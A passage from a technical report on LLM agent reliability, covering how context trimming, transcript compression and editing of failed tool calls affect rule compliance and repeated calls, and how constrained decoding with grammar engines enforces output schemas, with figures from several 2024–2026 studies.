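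This is weak evidence about trimming, because the shortening cut the rule as well as the surrounding text. A two-word prompt can hardly include a 35-word limit, so a short answer to it doesn't show that the model followed the limit. The reporting is also inconsistent. The same 27-word condition averages 6.5 out of 10 in one place and the equivalent of about 1.8 on that scale in another, and the list of models in the text doesn't match the one in the results.

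In a more relevant follow-up test from the same study, Baxi removed phrases from the system prompt that encouraged "comprehensive" and "detailed" answers, and compliance rose from near the bottom of the scale to near the top in all nine models. The size of that improvement is as doubtful as the other numbers, but the direction makes sense. A request for detail conflicts directly with a word limit, so deleting a few words of it could easily improve compliance more than deleting pages of neutral text.

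### What trimming gains, and for which rules

By a rough estimate from Gamage's results for all twelve models, removing the 20 surplus tools cut the share of runs that broke at least one of the eight rules by about 6 percentage points, averaged over models and depths. The reduction was 20 points for Nemotron Super 120B, 13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 10 for Qwen 3.5, but only 3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemma 4 31B had almost no violations to remove, and GPT-4o mini broke a rule in every run with or without the extra tools. The average reduction was about 13 points at turn 5, but at turn 25 seven of the twelve models showed no improvement or did slightly worse.

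Repeating an instruction seems to help more. The gain was 22 points in *MMMT-IF* and 13 to 18 points on average for Mittal's three models, though the other changes to the prompts inflate Mittal's figures. Reminders are most useful for rules that the model has to act on long after reading them, such as a required ending, and for prohibitions on things the model is otherwise likely to do in the task. They are less necessary for a requirement that every earlier answer already shows, such as the office agent's rule to answer only with a JSON tool call, as long as its first few calls are valid.

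Most of these models date from 2024 to early 2026, and none of the studies measured trimming or reminders on GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. None of them tested a rule against repeating an action, either. Gumaan's small agents had such a rule, and it had practically no effect on the probability of a constructed repeat. Distance and clutter can't explain that failure, because the transcripts were short and little text separated the rule from the next action. A reminder placed after line 5 of the office agent's context would bring the rule closer, but the failed call to `find_contact` would still be there for the agent to copy.

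## What happens when the record of past actions is removed

Harnesses also narrow a context by cutting or summarizing the transcript. This removes the text of a failed call, which the agent might otherwise copy, but it also removes the only evidence that the agent made the call. If the harness deletes lines 4 and 5 from the office agent's context, the context is the same as it was before the agent searched for "Dana". Under greedy decoding, the agent will search for "Dana" again, because the same context always yields the same action. With sampling, it may choose a different action, but only by chance.

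### Loops under context compression

The most detailed measurements come from Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *DeLoop*, a study by researchers at Google, Boston University and other universities. They count a step as a loop if the agent issues a call it has already made in the same run and gets exactly the same result:

step t is a loop if (call t, result t) = (call i, result i) for some earlier step i

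Calls that differ only in spacing or in the order of their arguments count as the same call. A repeated call that returns something new is not a loop. The loop rate is the share of runs with at least one loop.

Most of the tests used CodeGym, which turns programming problems into tasks that an agent solves through tool calls. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to count clusters of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server and got the position (3, 0). It then ran the same search twice more without marking that server as visited, so the search could only return (3, 0) again.

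The Qwen agents used greedy decoding and had up to 30 rounds per task. When the transcript passed a length limit, the harness kept the instructions, the task and the six latest messages, and the agent's own model summarized everything in between. Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history. With summaries, it looped in 51.0% of runs when the limit was 8,192 tokens, 57.3% at 4,096 and 64.7% at 2,048.

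The size of the increase varied widely between models, and Llama-3.1-8B showed none:

| Model | Limit (tokens) | Loop rate, full history | Loop rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 29.0% | 57.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4,096 | 33.3% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 | 26.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 1,400 | 40.8% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash | 1,400 | 46.5% | 65.5% |
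| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,400 | 33.1% | 61.9% |

The Gemini rows include only the tasks that ran long enough for the harness to compress something. Chen and colleagues also report a 2.9-fold increase for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but that figure compares these long runs with full-history runs of all lengths, and long runs contain more loops anyway. On the same tasks, the increase is 1.9-fold.

Averaged over six Qwen and Gemini models, 59.5% of runs with loops failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without them. The rates were 85% and 68% for Qwen3-8B, and 48% and 12% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are correlations, and a hard task could easily cause both the loop and the failure. Training that removed most of Qwen3-8B's loops hardly changed how many tasks it solved, though similar training raised success in two larger models.

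Compression itself causes some of the repetition. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) showed this with MiniMax-M3 in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web applications. At 590 points where the harness had compressed the transcript, the researchers restored the applications' state and let the agent continue for up to five actions, either from the summary or from the text it had replaced. With the summary, the agent's first action produced an error about 11 percentage points more often. Exact repeats of earlier calls rose by only 3 points at the first action and by more at the second. Both continuations started from the same state, so task difficulty can't explain the difference.

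Most of this damage is mild. A second AppWorld study, *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026), examined 197 compressions one at a time. Of these, 151 made the rest of the run longer, but only 12 added more than five steps, and 11 cut the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. With GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3, the share of tasks solved in all three runs fell much faster than the share solved at least once, which means the agents could still do the tasks but less consistently.

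### Removing one call from the record

Because a summary changes many things at once, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the record separately. They took 300 points in Qwen3-8B's compressed runs and built two versions of the context at each, one with the agent's most recent call and its result and one without them. The model wrote its next action eight times from each version. It repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing.

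The exact wording of the record mattered much less. A further test used 150 points at which the agent had gone into a loop, so the rates are higher to begin with:

| What the context contained about the earlier call | Share of samples that repeated it |
|---|---|
| The call and its result, word for word | 15.3% |
| A one-line statement of the call and its result | 17.6% |
| The same statement inside the summary | 16.5% |
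| The result, without saying the agent had run the call | 18.9% |
| Nothing | 43.3% |

Even keeping only the result worked nearly as well as keeping the full record. This makes sense for calls that fetch information, since an agent that already has the answer has little need to repeat the call.

In another test relevant to copying, they took 150 points where the agent looped in the evaluation runs and went back to the moment before it first made the repeated call. From there, Qwen3-8B wrote the call in 73.7% of samples. When a note said that the agent had proposed the call but not run it, the share was 73.9%, so mentioning the call without a result had no visible effect. Adding the result to the note lowered the share to 29.0%. With the real record, the share was 4.9% right after the call had run, but it had risen to 16.5% by the time the agent looped, with more text in between.

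The model also distinguished loops from sensible retries fairly well. With the record present, it called again in 51.7% of samples at 80 points where doing so was reasonable because an earlier call had returned a different result.

### Why a list of past actions doesn't solve the problem

Listing past actions in the summary made little difference to looping, though it should have helped if agents loop because summaries leave out what they have done. Qwen3-8B looped in 52.0% of runs when the summary included a trace of executed calls, 54.0% with a warning about past actions and 62.7% with a ledger of them, compared with 57.3% for the standard summary. Each variant ran once on 300 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. The standard instructions already asked for executed actions and their results, which may be why more explicit lists added so little.

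Some loops don't depend on missing records. In 25.2% of its compressed runs, Qwen3-8B repeated a call even though the full text of that call was still in its context, which is close to its loop rate with the full history. In another 32.1% of runs, it repeated only calls that the harness had summarized. Compression seems to have added these loops to the ones the model already produced.

Small risks per step are enough to explain why Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs. The model repeated a visible call in only 3.3% of samples, but with the full history it took about 12 steps per task, and a 3.3% risk at each of 12 steps would produce a repeat in about a third of runs (1 − 0.967¹² ≈ 0.33). The close match is partly luck, since the experiment that measured the 3.3% covered only the latest call and used compressed contexts.

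A summary may also preserve a fact while weakening its effect on the next action. Min and colleagues measured how far MiniMax-M3's choice of next call shifted from its choice with the full history, where 0 means no shift. The shift was 0.149 when the latest stretch of the transcript stayed in its original form, 0.233 when the harness had moved it into the summary, and 0.289 when it was missing. Summarizing the latest steps therefore lost more than half the benefit of having them.

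Compression also affected format. AppWorld agents have to end a task in a prescribed way. At the last step before the end, with a 2,000-token limit, MiniMax-M3 did this in 37.3% of samples when given a summary, 60.6% when given the full history and 68.1% when the harness had dropped the oldest text. Keeping recent turns in their original form may help because they show the agent where it is in the task, or because they are examples of the format.

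Better instructions for the summarizer recovered some of the loss. MiniMax-M3 solved 85.7% of AppWorld tasks without compression, 71.4% with the best existing summary prompt, and 77.1% with a prompt that Min and colleagues tuned to avoid errors and repeated calls.

### Deleting or describing a failed call

Most calls in these experiments worked, and the agent gained nothing by repeating them. Gumaan tested the effect of editing the record of failed calls. In the runs with Qwen2.5-0.5B, one harness deleted each failed step, and another replaced it with a short description that software generated from the type of error. If the agent had misnamed an argument of `find_contact`, for example, the description would include the tool's name, the kind of error and a note that the call was "not repeatable", but not the call itself.

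| Treatment of a failed call | Failed actions that exactly repeat an earlier failure | Runs that end in a loop | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept with its error message | 31% | 29% | 42% |
| Deleted | 80% | 67% | 33% |
| Replaced by a description | 16% | 8% | 33% |

Deletion increased repetition by far the most, by 49 percentage points in the paired comparison (95% interval 33 to 64). The 80% rate is about as high as the rate can go, because an agent with six steps that gets stuck at the second one fails five times, and four of those failures are repeats.

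The repeat rate was 14 points lower with the description in the paired comparison, but the interval runs from −32 to +2, so the description may have had no effect. Task success was 8 points lower with each edit, and both intervals include zero.

The description looked much more effective when Gumaan measured the probability of constructed mistakes, where it removed 76% of the increase that the ordinary record had caused. A bare "[attempt 1 failed]" worked at least as well in the two models tested with both, so the benefit came from removing the call, not from a well-written diagnosis. An agent still needs some diagnosis to find a better call.

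The unit-conversion task shows why the description did less in the free runs. With the standard transcript, the agent wrote the same invalid call five times. It did the same when the harness described the failure and the failed call was no longer in its context, so it couldn't have been copying. The task, the tool descriptions and the converted number were still in its context, and they led it to the same call again.

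### Yang's case for a clean restart

These results seem to contradict a common piece of advice. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, recommends clearing the context before every retry and calls this "always beneficial". The argument rests on a mathematical model in which an attempt consists of T tool calls that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each call fails with probability ε₀. On later attempts, the failed one is still in the context and raises this to ε₁. The chance that a whole attempt succeeds is then

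p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T for the first attempt, and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T for later ones

and the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

with the failures kept: 1 − (1 − p₀) × (1 − p₁)^(K−1)

with a clean restart each time: 1 − (1 − p₀)^K

Since p₁ is smaller than p₀ by assumption, the clean restart always comes out ahead. The question is whether the assumptions hold.

Yang tests the model on figures from Verdent, a company whose coding agent fixed 76.1% of the bugs in a benchmark on its first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts had been independent, three would have fixed 98.6%. The model matches the 81.2% result only if later attempts succeed just 11.3% of the time, which corresponds to an error rate per step about seven times as high as on the first attempt.

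The model fits these numbers almost perfectly, but a close fit was almost guaranteed because p₁ can take whatever value matches the one remaining number. A simpler explanation is that the bugs left after a first attempt are the hard ones, so later attempts would do worse even with a clean context. Yang acknowledges that the model leaves out task difficulty and reports two agents that did start afresh each time. One of them, USEagent, solved 33.2% of its tasks on the first attempt and 49.5% within five, whereas independent attempts would be expected to solve 86.7%. Applying the same formula to USEagent gives a success rate of about 7% for later attempts, which would imply severe "contamination" even though its attempts shared no context. Verdent's figures are therefore weak evidence that old failures do harm.

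The other assumption is that each clean attempt is an independent draw. Greedy decoding breaks this assumption. If nothing else has changed, the second attempt is identical to the first, so the chance of success stays at p₀ however often the agent tries. Gumaan's agent was in this position each time the harness deleted a failure.

A clean restart is more reasonable when the agent samples. In the invented example from the start of this report, the wrong continuation of the office agent's call had a probability of 0.55. A greedy agent would choose it on every fresh attempt, while an agent that samples would choose it five times in a row only about 5% of the time. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, Aphale and Singh (2026) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write programs for a simulated robot arm and collected 252 that failed. When they reset the scene and left the failed program out of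 the prompt, fresh samples from the model succeeded within five retries in 68.3% of cases.

Adding a few lines of guidance, such as an instruction to grasp an object before lifting it, raised the success rate to 85.3%. Guidance chosen for a different kind of failure on the same task did equally well, at 86.1%, so the guidance didn't need to match the failure. When the prompt showed the failed program and asked for an edit, only 21.4% of cases succeeded. Asking for an edit also changed what the model was supposed to do, and Aphale and Singh don't separate that effect from the effect of showing the failure, so the result is weaker support for removing failures than the low rate suggests.

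Sampling doesn't reliably prevent loops. Under compression, Qwen3-8B looped in 63.3% of runs at a temperature of 0.7, slightly more than with greedy decoding, although it solved a few more tasks. Restarting also discards the agent's correct work. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) cites earlier work on coding agents in which continuing a run worked better than starting over with the same number of tokens.

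### Why both kinds of result can be true

In Gumaan's first experiments, the record of a failed call made that call more likely. In the runs with deletion, and in those of Chen and colleagues, agents repeated themselves more without a record. Both results can be true because deleting the record returns the call's probability to what it was before the agent made the call, and that starting probability differed enormously between the experiments.

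In the first experiments, Gumaan chose mistakes that the models had hardly any tendency to make on their own. The models made these calls almost only by copying text in the context, so removing that text removed the main cause. In the free runs, the failed call was the agent's own first choice. Deleting the record restored a context in which that call was the most probable action, and also removed the error message, which had at least sometimes led to a different choice.

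The two studies also differ in their models and calls. Qwen3-8B has about 16 times as many parameters as the model in Gumaan's runs, and larger models may copy less. Most of the recorded calls for Qwen3-8B had succeeded, so the record contained an answer the agent could use. After an error message, an agent has a reason to stop making the call but often still needs the result. Measuring corrective gain on Qwen3-8B and on models' own mistakes would show how much each difference matters, but no one has done either.

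### What to keep in the transcript

After a successful call, the harness should keep the result and some indication of what produced it. Gumaan concludes that the context must also change after a failed call, so the harness should add information about the failure but leave out the failed action itself. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) also concludes from practical experience that the context must change, arguing that a retry with the same prompt, evidence and files "has learned nothing about the failure".

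The second half has less support. The evidence comes from models with at most 1.7 billion parameters, and even for those models the benefit in free runs was uncertain. For Qwen3-8B, a reworded record worked about as well as the original.

Removing a failed exchange from the transcript can cause other problems. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One version of the transcript replaced the failed exchange with a note that gave the tool, its arguments, the error and a sentence of advice. Another kept the exchange and added the same note in a new user message. Removing the exchange made the Llama models much worse at deciding when to stop, and keeping it avoided this. Across all models, keeping the exchange did no worse than removing it on constructed tasks, but neither version was best for every model. Both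 notes repeated the failed arguments, so the experiment doesn't test whether hiding the failed call helps.

For the office agent, the harness could replace lines 4 and 5 with "find_contact failed: a first name alone is not enough, use the exact full name". Gumaan's automatic descriptions are less specific. For this error, the agent would learn only that there was no such contact, not which name it had already tried.

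A description can also be wrong about whether to try again. Gumaan's template labels every failed call "not repeatable", which is false after a dropped connection. Larger models may need to be told to retry in that situation. In Woo and colleagues' tests of temporary errors, where the right response was to repeat the call, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters did so at most 37% of the time, and one of those five never did.

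## How constrained decoding enforces a format

Constrained decoding restricts what the decoder can output, without changing the context. Rewording a rule, moving it or trimming the transcript changes only what the model reads, so the model can still write anything.

### The masking loop

The developer supplies a schema, which describes the permitted fields of an answer and their types. Software called a grammar engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that determines which strings are valid. The model then writes its answer in a loop:

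1. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
2. The engine, which tracks how far the answer has got through the grammar, works out which tokens may come next. A token is allowed if at least one valid answer starts with the text so far plus that token.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero. The list of allowed and forbidden tokens is called a mask.
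4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they add up to 1 again.
5. The decoder picks a token, greedily or by sampling.
6. The engine updates its position in the grammar, and the loop starts again. It stops when the grammar allows the answer to end and the decoder picks the token that ends it.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for steps 3 and 4. If p(s) is the probability of token s given everything before it, then

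masked p(s) = p(s) / Z if s is allowed, and 0 if it is not

Z = the sum of p(s) over all allowed tokens

In practice, engines usually apply the mask one step earlier, to the raw scores from which the model's probabilities are computed. As Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) explain in *XGrammar*, setting a token's score to minus infinity gives it a probability of zero and preserves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities, so the mask doesn't change which of two allowed tokens is more likely. Even if the allowed tokens have a total probability of only 0.001, dividing by that total makes each of them a thousand times more likely, and the decoder picks one of them.

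### A one-field schema, token by token

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains the method with a schema that requires one field, `value`, which must be a number, and permits no others. Here is how an engine might handle that schema. The token divisions are only illustrative, since each model has its own vocabulary.

| Text so far | Some allowed tokens | Some forbidden tokens | Decoder picks |
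|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | `{` and `{"` | `Sure`, `[`, `42` | `{"` |
| `{"` | `v`, `val`, `value` | `name`, `{` | `val` |
| `{"val` | `u`, `ue` | `id`, `{` | `ue` |
| `{"value` | `"` and `":` | `s`, `}` | `":` |
| `{"value":` | `4`, `42`, `-` | `"`, `forty`, `true` | `42` |
| `{"value":42` | `0`, `.`, `}` | `,` and `"` | `}` |
| `{"value":42}` | the token that ends the answer | `Hope`, `{` | the end |

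The format allows an opening brace at the start of the answer but not after `{"val`, so the engine needs a new mask after every token.

In the fifth row, the mask rules out a quotation mark even if the model gives it the highest probability. In the sixth row, it rules out a comma because no other field may follow. The mask always allows another digit, however, and 42 and 43 are equally valid under the grammar.

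### Finite-state machines and grammars

The simplest kind of engine is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed set of states, a rule that gives the next state for each state and character, a starting state, and some accepting states in which the text may end. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) calls a state live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. The mask for a state q follows directly:

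allowed(q) = all tokens whose characters lead from q to a live state

Checking the whole vocabulary against this definition at every step is slow. Willard and Louf (2023), in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, pointed out that the set of allowed tokens depends only on the current state, so software can compute it for every state in advance and store the results in an index. Their example uses a machine for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five strings: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, every string except `A` is allowed. If the decoder picks `1`, the same four remain allowed. If it picks `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` are allowed next. During generation, the engine looks up the current state in the index, which on average takes the same time whether the vocabulary has five tokens or 50,000.

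A finite-state machine can't handle unlimited nesting. To accept `[[[1]]]` and reject `[[[1]]`, an engine has to track how many brackets are open, and a machine with a fixed number of states can do this only up to a fixed depth. A context-free grammar removes this limit because its rules can refer to themselves. For example, one rule might define a value as a number, a string, or a list of values. An engine for such a grammar is called a pushdown automaton, a state machine with a stack. It adds an entry when it enters a nested rule and removes the entry when it leaves.

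OpenAI gives the example of a web page whose components can contain other components to any depth. The office agent's calls have only a tool name and a few flat arguments, so a finite-state machine would be enough to enforce their format.

### Tokens that don't match the grammar

Grammars use symbols such as a string, a number or a comma, but a model's tokens follow other boundaries. Moskal, Nori and colleagues, in *LLGuidance*, show how Llama's vocabulary divides this line of JSON:

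`{"question":"THE ULTIMATE","answer":42}`

The word "ULTIMATE" takes three tokens, `U`, `LT` and `IMATE`, so the engine has to check fragments of a string before the string is complete. A single token can also span several symbols. For example, the token `":"` closes the field's name, adds the colon and opens the value.

An engine that handles this badly can forbid tokens it should allow. In *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025) found such bugs in existing tools, and found that some tools never finished preparing simple grammars. Wrongly forbidden tokens are hard to notice because the output is still valid, even though the model can no longer give some answers that the grammar allows.

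One solution is a table with an entry for each token and each position inside a symbol, listing the sequences of symbols that the token could complete or begin. While the model writes, the engine compares these sequences with the ones the grammar permits next and masks the tokens that don't fit. Building the table was on average 17.7 times faster than the preparation in a comparable tool, and computing each mask took 5 to 32 milliseconds.

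### Keeping the cost low

Even 5 milliseconds per token is a lot, because an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took only about 6 milliseconds to produce a token in one of the tests by Dong and colleagues.

Willard and Louf's index doesn't carry over directly to grammars with a stack, because a stack can grow without limit and no index can list every possible one. XGrammar, the engine that Dong and colleagues built, indexes only the top of the stack, which is enough to decide most tokens. Inside a string, for example, the letter "a" is allowed regardless of what surrounds the string. The token `"]`, which closes the string and then a list, is allowed only if the string is inside a list, so the engine has to look further down the stack. With a JSON grammar and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, 1,134 tokens needed this extra check, and a further optimization cut the number to 120.

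Together with other improvements, this reduced the time per mask from 65.8 to 0.018 milliseconds. XGrammar also computes the mask on the CPU while the GPU runs the model, so most of the remaining mask time adds no delay. Enforcing a JSON schema for a single user raised the time per token from 6.2 to 6.3 milliseconds.

Moskal and colleagues' engine, llguidance, prepares almost nothing in advance. It arranges the vocabulary as a tree in which tokens with the same beginning share a branch. If the grammar requires a number, the engine rejects the letter "a" once and skips "ab", "and" and every other token on that branch. They report an average of about 50 microseconds per mask on a benchmark of difficult schemas, and a start-up time of 2 milliseconds. XGrammar's masks were often faster, but its preparation could take seconds or minutes, and masks that didn't suit the prepared index were much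 slower. These are the developers' own comparisons with their competitors, though OpenAI had switched to llguidance by May 2025.

Preparation time is a bigger problem for agents than for programs that always use one schema, because an agent may have dozens of tools and the set can change from one request to the next. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed an engine for this case in *XGrammar-2*. It reuses masks for the parts that different grammars share, and it delays much of the preparation for each part of a grammar until the model reaches that part. They report that it compiles tool-call grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines.

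XGrammar-2 can also switch grammars in the middle of an answer. The model writes ordinary text until it produces a tag that names a tool. The engine then enforces that tool's schema until the call is complete, and the model goes back to writing ordinary text.

### Prompts, JSON mode, schemas and strict tools

Developers have four common ways to get JSON from a model, and they differ in how much they enforce. A prompt that asks for JSON enforces nothing. JSON mode, an older setting in OpenAI's service, ensures that the output is valid JSON but not that it has the right fields. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* recommends enforcing a schema instead whenever possible, because this also ensures the right fields. Strict tool use applies a schema to the arguments of a tool call.

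The table compares them on three mistakes the office agent could make, leaving aside the exceptions described below.

| Method | "Sorry, I could not find Dana" | `{"answer": "Dana"}` | `find_contact` with the number 7 as the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt that asks for JSON | possible | possible | possible |
| JSON mode | prevented | possible | possible |
| Schema for the whole answer | prevented | prevented | prevented |
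| Strict tool use | possible instead of a call | prevented within a call | prevented |

According to Anthropic, strict tool use (the last row) guarantees that the tool's name is valid and that its input matches the schema. It does not require the model to call a tool. Unless the developer separately requires a call, the office agent could still write "I will look up Dana Bergmann's address now" and break its format rule.

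Once a call has begun, however, strict tool use prevents the mistake in Roig's transcripts where Granite kept leaving off the final brace, because the engine won't let the call end without it.

A schema can also contain facts about the task. If the `name` field permits only the full names in the address book, the agent can't search for "Dana". After those four letters, the decoder blocks the closing quotation mark, so the model has to continue toward "Dana Bergmann" or another listed name that starts with "Dana". This prevents the failed call, but only because the developer foresaw it. Banning repeated calls would require a mask built from the agent's history.

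### How masking distorts the model's choices

The engine masks tokens that can't lead to a valid answer, but it doesn't account for how likely the model is to reach a valid answer from each token that remains. The model's answers are therefore distributed differently from the ideal, which is what you would get by letting it write freely and discarding every invalid answer.

Suppose the office agent needs to look up Thursday's appointments. The right tool is `list_events`, but the model tends to call `read_calendar`, which doesn't exist. In this invented example, the model starts the tool's name with `read_` with probability 0.9 and with `list_` with probability 0.1. After `read_`, it completes a valid name only 1% of the time, by writing `read_file`, which is an existing tool. After `list_`, it always completes a valid name.

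| Start of the name | Model's probability | Valid continuations | Share with masking | Share if invalid answers are discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: `read_` | 0.9 | 1% | 90% | 8% |
| B: `list_` | 0.1 | 100% | 10% | 92% |

Both beginnings can lead to a valid name, so the mask allows both, and the decoder picks A 90% of the time. Once it has picked A, the mask forbids `calendar` and leaves only `file`, so the agent makes a correctly formatted call to the wrong tool.

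If the software instead discards invalid answers and tries again, A survives with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B with probability 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A's share of the valid answers is 0.009 / 0.109, or about 8%. This method, called rejection sampling, gives exactly the model's own distribution over valid answers, but it would take about nine attempts on average here and could take millions with a stricter grammar.

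Nguyen and colleagues' formula shows where the difference comes from. The masked probability of a whole answer is its original probability divided by the Z of every step:

masked p(answer) = p(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Rejection sampling divides the probability of every valid answer by the same number, 0.109 in this example. Masking divides `read_file` by 0.01 and `list_events` by 1, so the answer that needed the most correction gets the largest boost. The divisor Z never exceeds 1, so masking never makes a valid answer less likely than in free writing. But here `list_events` stays at 10%, and `read_file` gains all the probability that the invalid answers lose.

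The distortion is small when the model would have kept to the format anyway, because every Z is then close to 1. It should therefore matter most for weaker models and unusual formats.

Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, showed that masking can make a model less likely to do what the prompt asks. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time without constraints. When they used masking to enforce a grammar that permits only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. The model started with 0 about half the time, and the only string it could then complete was 00000.

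### Correcting the distortion

Park, Wang and colleagues call the task of sampling valid answers in the model's own proportions grammar-aligned decoding. It requires one more factor at each step:

corrected p(s) ∝ p(s) × c(s)

Here c(s) is the probability that the model, generating without constraints after token s, would produce a valid answer. In the office example, c is 0.01 for A and 1 for B. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however unlikely.

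Computing c exactly would require considering every possible continuation, so their algorithm, ASAp, estimates it from the answers it has already generated. The first answer comes from ordinary masking. ASAp then records how much probability the mask removed and lowers its estimate of c for the beginnings of that answer, which makes the next answer less likely to start the same way. With enough answers, the estimates converge on the right values. But an agent normally needs one action for each context and never sees exactly the same context again, so it would have few chances to benefit.

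Learning the correction beforehand takes less computation. For each grammar, *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) trains a small predictor of c on 1,000 answers that a model wrote without constraints. The predictor uses only the candidate token and information the engine already has about its position. On average, this brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the ideal than masking did, measured by KL divergence, and generation took at most 25% longer. ASAp was up to 20 times slower than masking and, with the number of samples it had in these tests, ended up further from the ideal. The tests covered formulas and database queries rather than tool calls. An agent whose tools change often would need a newly trained predictor for each new grammar.

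Other researchers generate several partial answers at once and drop the unpromising ones, as Dang, Song and colleagues (2026) do in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*. Others train the model to suit the grammar, as in *GrammarRL* (2026). According to Dang and colleagues, OpenAI and the common open-source engines still use plain masking for constrained decoding.

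### What providers guarantee

A schema guarantees the form of an answer but not its content. Willard and Louf prompted GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for the year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it produced rambling text about 1895 and an invented place near Paris. When they required a year starting with 19, it generated 1952, which has the right form but is 24 years too late.

The format guarantee also has exceptions. As of December 2026, Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three cases in which an answer may not match its schema.

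If the model refuses a request for safety reasons, the refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response still has a success status code, so a harness has to check the separate field that gives the reason the model stopped. Anthropic warns that a schema may itself cause a refusal if a field asks for the model's step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

An answer can also reach its token limit before it is complete. The mask ensures that the text so far could still become valid, but not that the model will finish it within the limit. Dang and colleagues give the example of a model that keeps opening braces. The mask allows each one, but the output is invalid if the model reaches the limit before closing them. They propose a stricter mask that allows only closing braces once there are just enough tokens left to close the open ones. Anthropic advises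 retrying with a higher limit.

The third exception is capitalization. When a schema lists the permitted values of a field, Claude may return one of them with different capitalization, such as "Conversation Topic 3" where the schema has "Conversation topic 3". This causes no error or special stop reason, so Anthropic tells developers to ignore capitalization when they compare values.

When OpenAI introduced its own version of constrained decoding in 2024, it warned that output might not match the schema if the model refused a request, reached a token limit, or made several tool calls in parallel.

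### Rules that a schema can't enforce

The mask doesn't enforce every rule a schema can contain. Anthropic's service doesn't support minimum and maximum values for numbers or limits on the length of a string. For the length of a list, it can only require at least one item. It also doesn't support recursive schemas, like the one for OpenAI's nested web page. A request that uses an unsupported feature returns an error.

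Most of Anthropic's software libraries avoid the error by rewriting the schema. If a number must be at least 100, they remove the minimum from the schema and add it to the field's description, which the model reads. Some then check the finished answer against the original schema. The limit is now an ordinary instruction, so the model can break it while writing the answer.

These limits come from the service, not from constrained decoding in general. Moskal and colleagues describe how llguidance handles a string of at most 20 characters, and one of Willard and Louf's examples restricts each part of an internet address to numbers from 0 to 255. Developers can also work around some of the limits. In one of Anthropic's examples, the schema for a flight search restricts the number of passengers to between one and ten by listing all ten numbers as permitted values.

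Anthropic also limits schema complexity, because a complicated schema can produce a very large grammar. A request can include at most 20 strict tools, and its strict schemas can contain a combined total of at most 24 optional parameters and 16 parameters with alternative types. Each optional parameter roughly doubles part of the grammar, since the engine has to allow for answers with and without it. A request within these limits still fails if the combined grammar is too large or takes more than 180 seconds to compile. The service keeps a compiled grammar for 24 hours after its last use, but changing a schema's structure requires recompiling.

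An agent with many tools can easily exceed these limits. The agent in Gamage's experiment had 23 tools, only three of which it needed, and Anthropic accepts at most 20 as strict. Anthropic suggests reserving strict mode for tools where a malformed call would do real damage. For the other tools, the schema is only an instruction, which the model may fail to follow.

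## How far structured output removes format failures

OpenAI introduced its own version of constrained decoding in August 2024 and tested its models on a set of complex JSON schemas. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 matched the schema in less than 40% of its outputs. A new version of GPT-4o, which the company had trained to handle complicated schemas, reached 93% without constrained decoding and 100% with it.

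GPT-4o was also a newer model, so training on schemas may not explain all of the rise from 40% to 93%. The rise from 93% to 100% is easier to interpret because only the decoder changed. Training had made invalid tokens unlikely, and the mask removed the remaining failures. A 7% failure rate is high for an agent, which would complete 20 independent calls without a malformed one only about 23% of the time.

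### Which schemas an engine can enforce

OpenAI chose the schemas for its own test. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, collected 9,558 schemas from real software, such as tool definitions and configuration files, and ran six grammar engines on most of them. They recorded whether each engine accepted a schema and whether the output then matched it. The ratio shows how far a developer can trust an engine that has accepted a schema:

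compliance rate = share of schemas with a matching output / share of schemas accepted

The table shows the share of all schemas with a matching output. The last three columns cover schemas from GitHub, grouped by their number of fields.

| Engine | Tool definitions | 10–30 fields | 30–100 fields | 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
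| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI's service | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |

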